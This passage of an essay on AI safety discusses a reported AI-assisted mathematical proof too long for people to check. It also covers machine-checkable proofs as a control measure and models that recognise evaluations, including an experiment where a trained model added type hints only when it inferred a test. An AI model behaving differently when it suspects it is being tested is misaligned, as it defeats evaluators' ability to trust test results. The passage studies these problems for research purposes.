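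Knowledge leakage can't account for this result, because nobody had a proof for the model to remember. The result shows what a model can do when working as an agent with a mathematician. A prompt to write as an ordinary person might produce much weaker work, but not because the underlying system is incapable of anything better. In experiments, simulated pupils used methods they weren't supposed to know, which suggests that a prompt is an unreliable way to limit what the system does.

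It is harder to say whether the proof exceeds the "max human" level. A large group could write a proof this long, since 136 people each writing 100 lines every working day would produce 17 million lines in five years. But the group might not find the argument, which generations of mathematicians had failed to do. Either way, a model asked for a result this difficult should now assign the highest probability to an AI author, as it already would for an exceptionally strong game of chess. This leaves fewer valuable requests in mathematics for which a human author is plausible.

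A user might accept an AI author and check the work instead. Hubinger and colleagues considered allowing a model to produce only machine-checkable proofs, so that even a malign author would have difficulty causing harm. They were pessimistic because people can't formally verify most of what they want from AI and a checker may have flaws. The Riemann proof shows that the method can work well when the goal has a precise statement, but that people may understand little of what they have verified. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

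Safety research rarely has a goal this precise. A proposed alignment method may depend on assumptions about how models behave outside training, which no proof checker can confirm. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models "aren't really superhuman yet". That no longer describes mathematics, where a model has contributed to a proof that people can't realistically check by reading. If the same happens in safety research, reviewers won't be able to rely on their own understanding, and proposals that keep the work understandable to people will be more valuable but harder to carry out.

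### Models that recognise a test

In a 2025 essay, Hubinger notes signs that models are getting better at recognising evaluations. This weakens the evidence from leakage tests, especially those built from short artificial scenes with one obvious secret. A model could stay within the simulated person's knowledge in such a scene but not in ordinary use. This wouldn't require malice, because training may have taught the model to behave differently in situations that look like tests.

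In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) to Python code only during evaluations. The documents gave no examples of this behaviour, but the model then added type hints when a prompt mentioned an evaluation or gave it enough clues to infer one. Future models trained on published reports that models avoid later facts in tests could conceivably learn to do the same.

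Hubinger suggests evaluating models on data from real use, although he expects them to eventually recognise these tests too, because the data comes from the past. To test for leakage, researchers could hide twin versions of a fact in ordinary tasks and check whether the results differ. They could also compare the model's internal activity when it appears to suspect a test with its activity when it doesn't. Its test results would be more credible if it stayed within the boundary equally well in both cases.

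A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem for conditioning itself, as well as for the evidence. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may also be able to tell an invented history from a real one. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can prevent this by making the invented history more convincing, because some things, such as the prime factors of a huge number, are much easier to check than to fake. A model might notice that a document supposedly from the future lacks something that would be easy to verify but that nobody today could produce.

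They therefore place more hope in a model that knows the history is invented but still predicts what would have followed if it were real. This would solve the problem of recognition, but the model must know one history while reasoning consistently from another. Leakage experiments test this ability, and their results are the most direct evidence against relying on it today.
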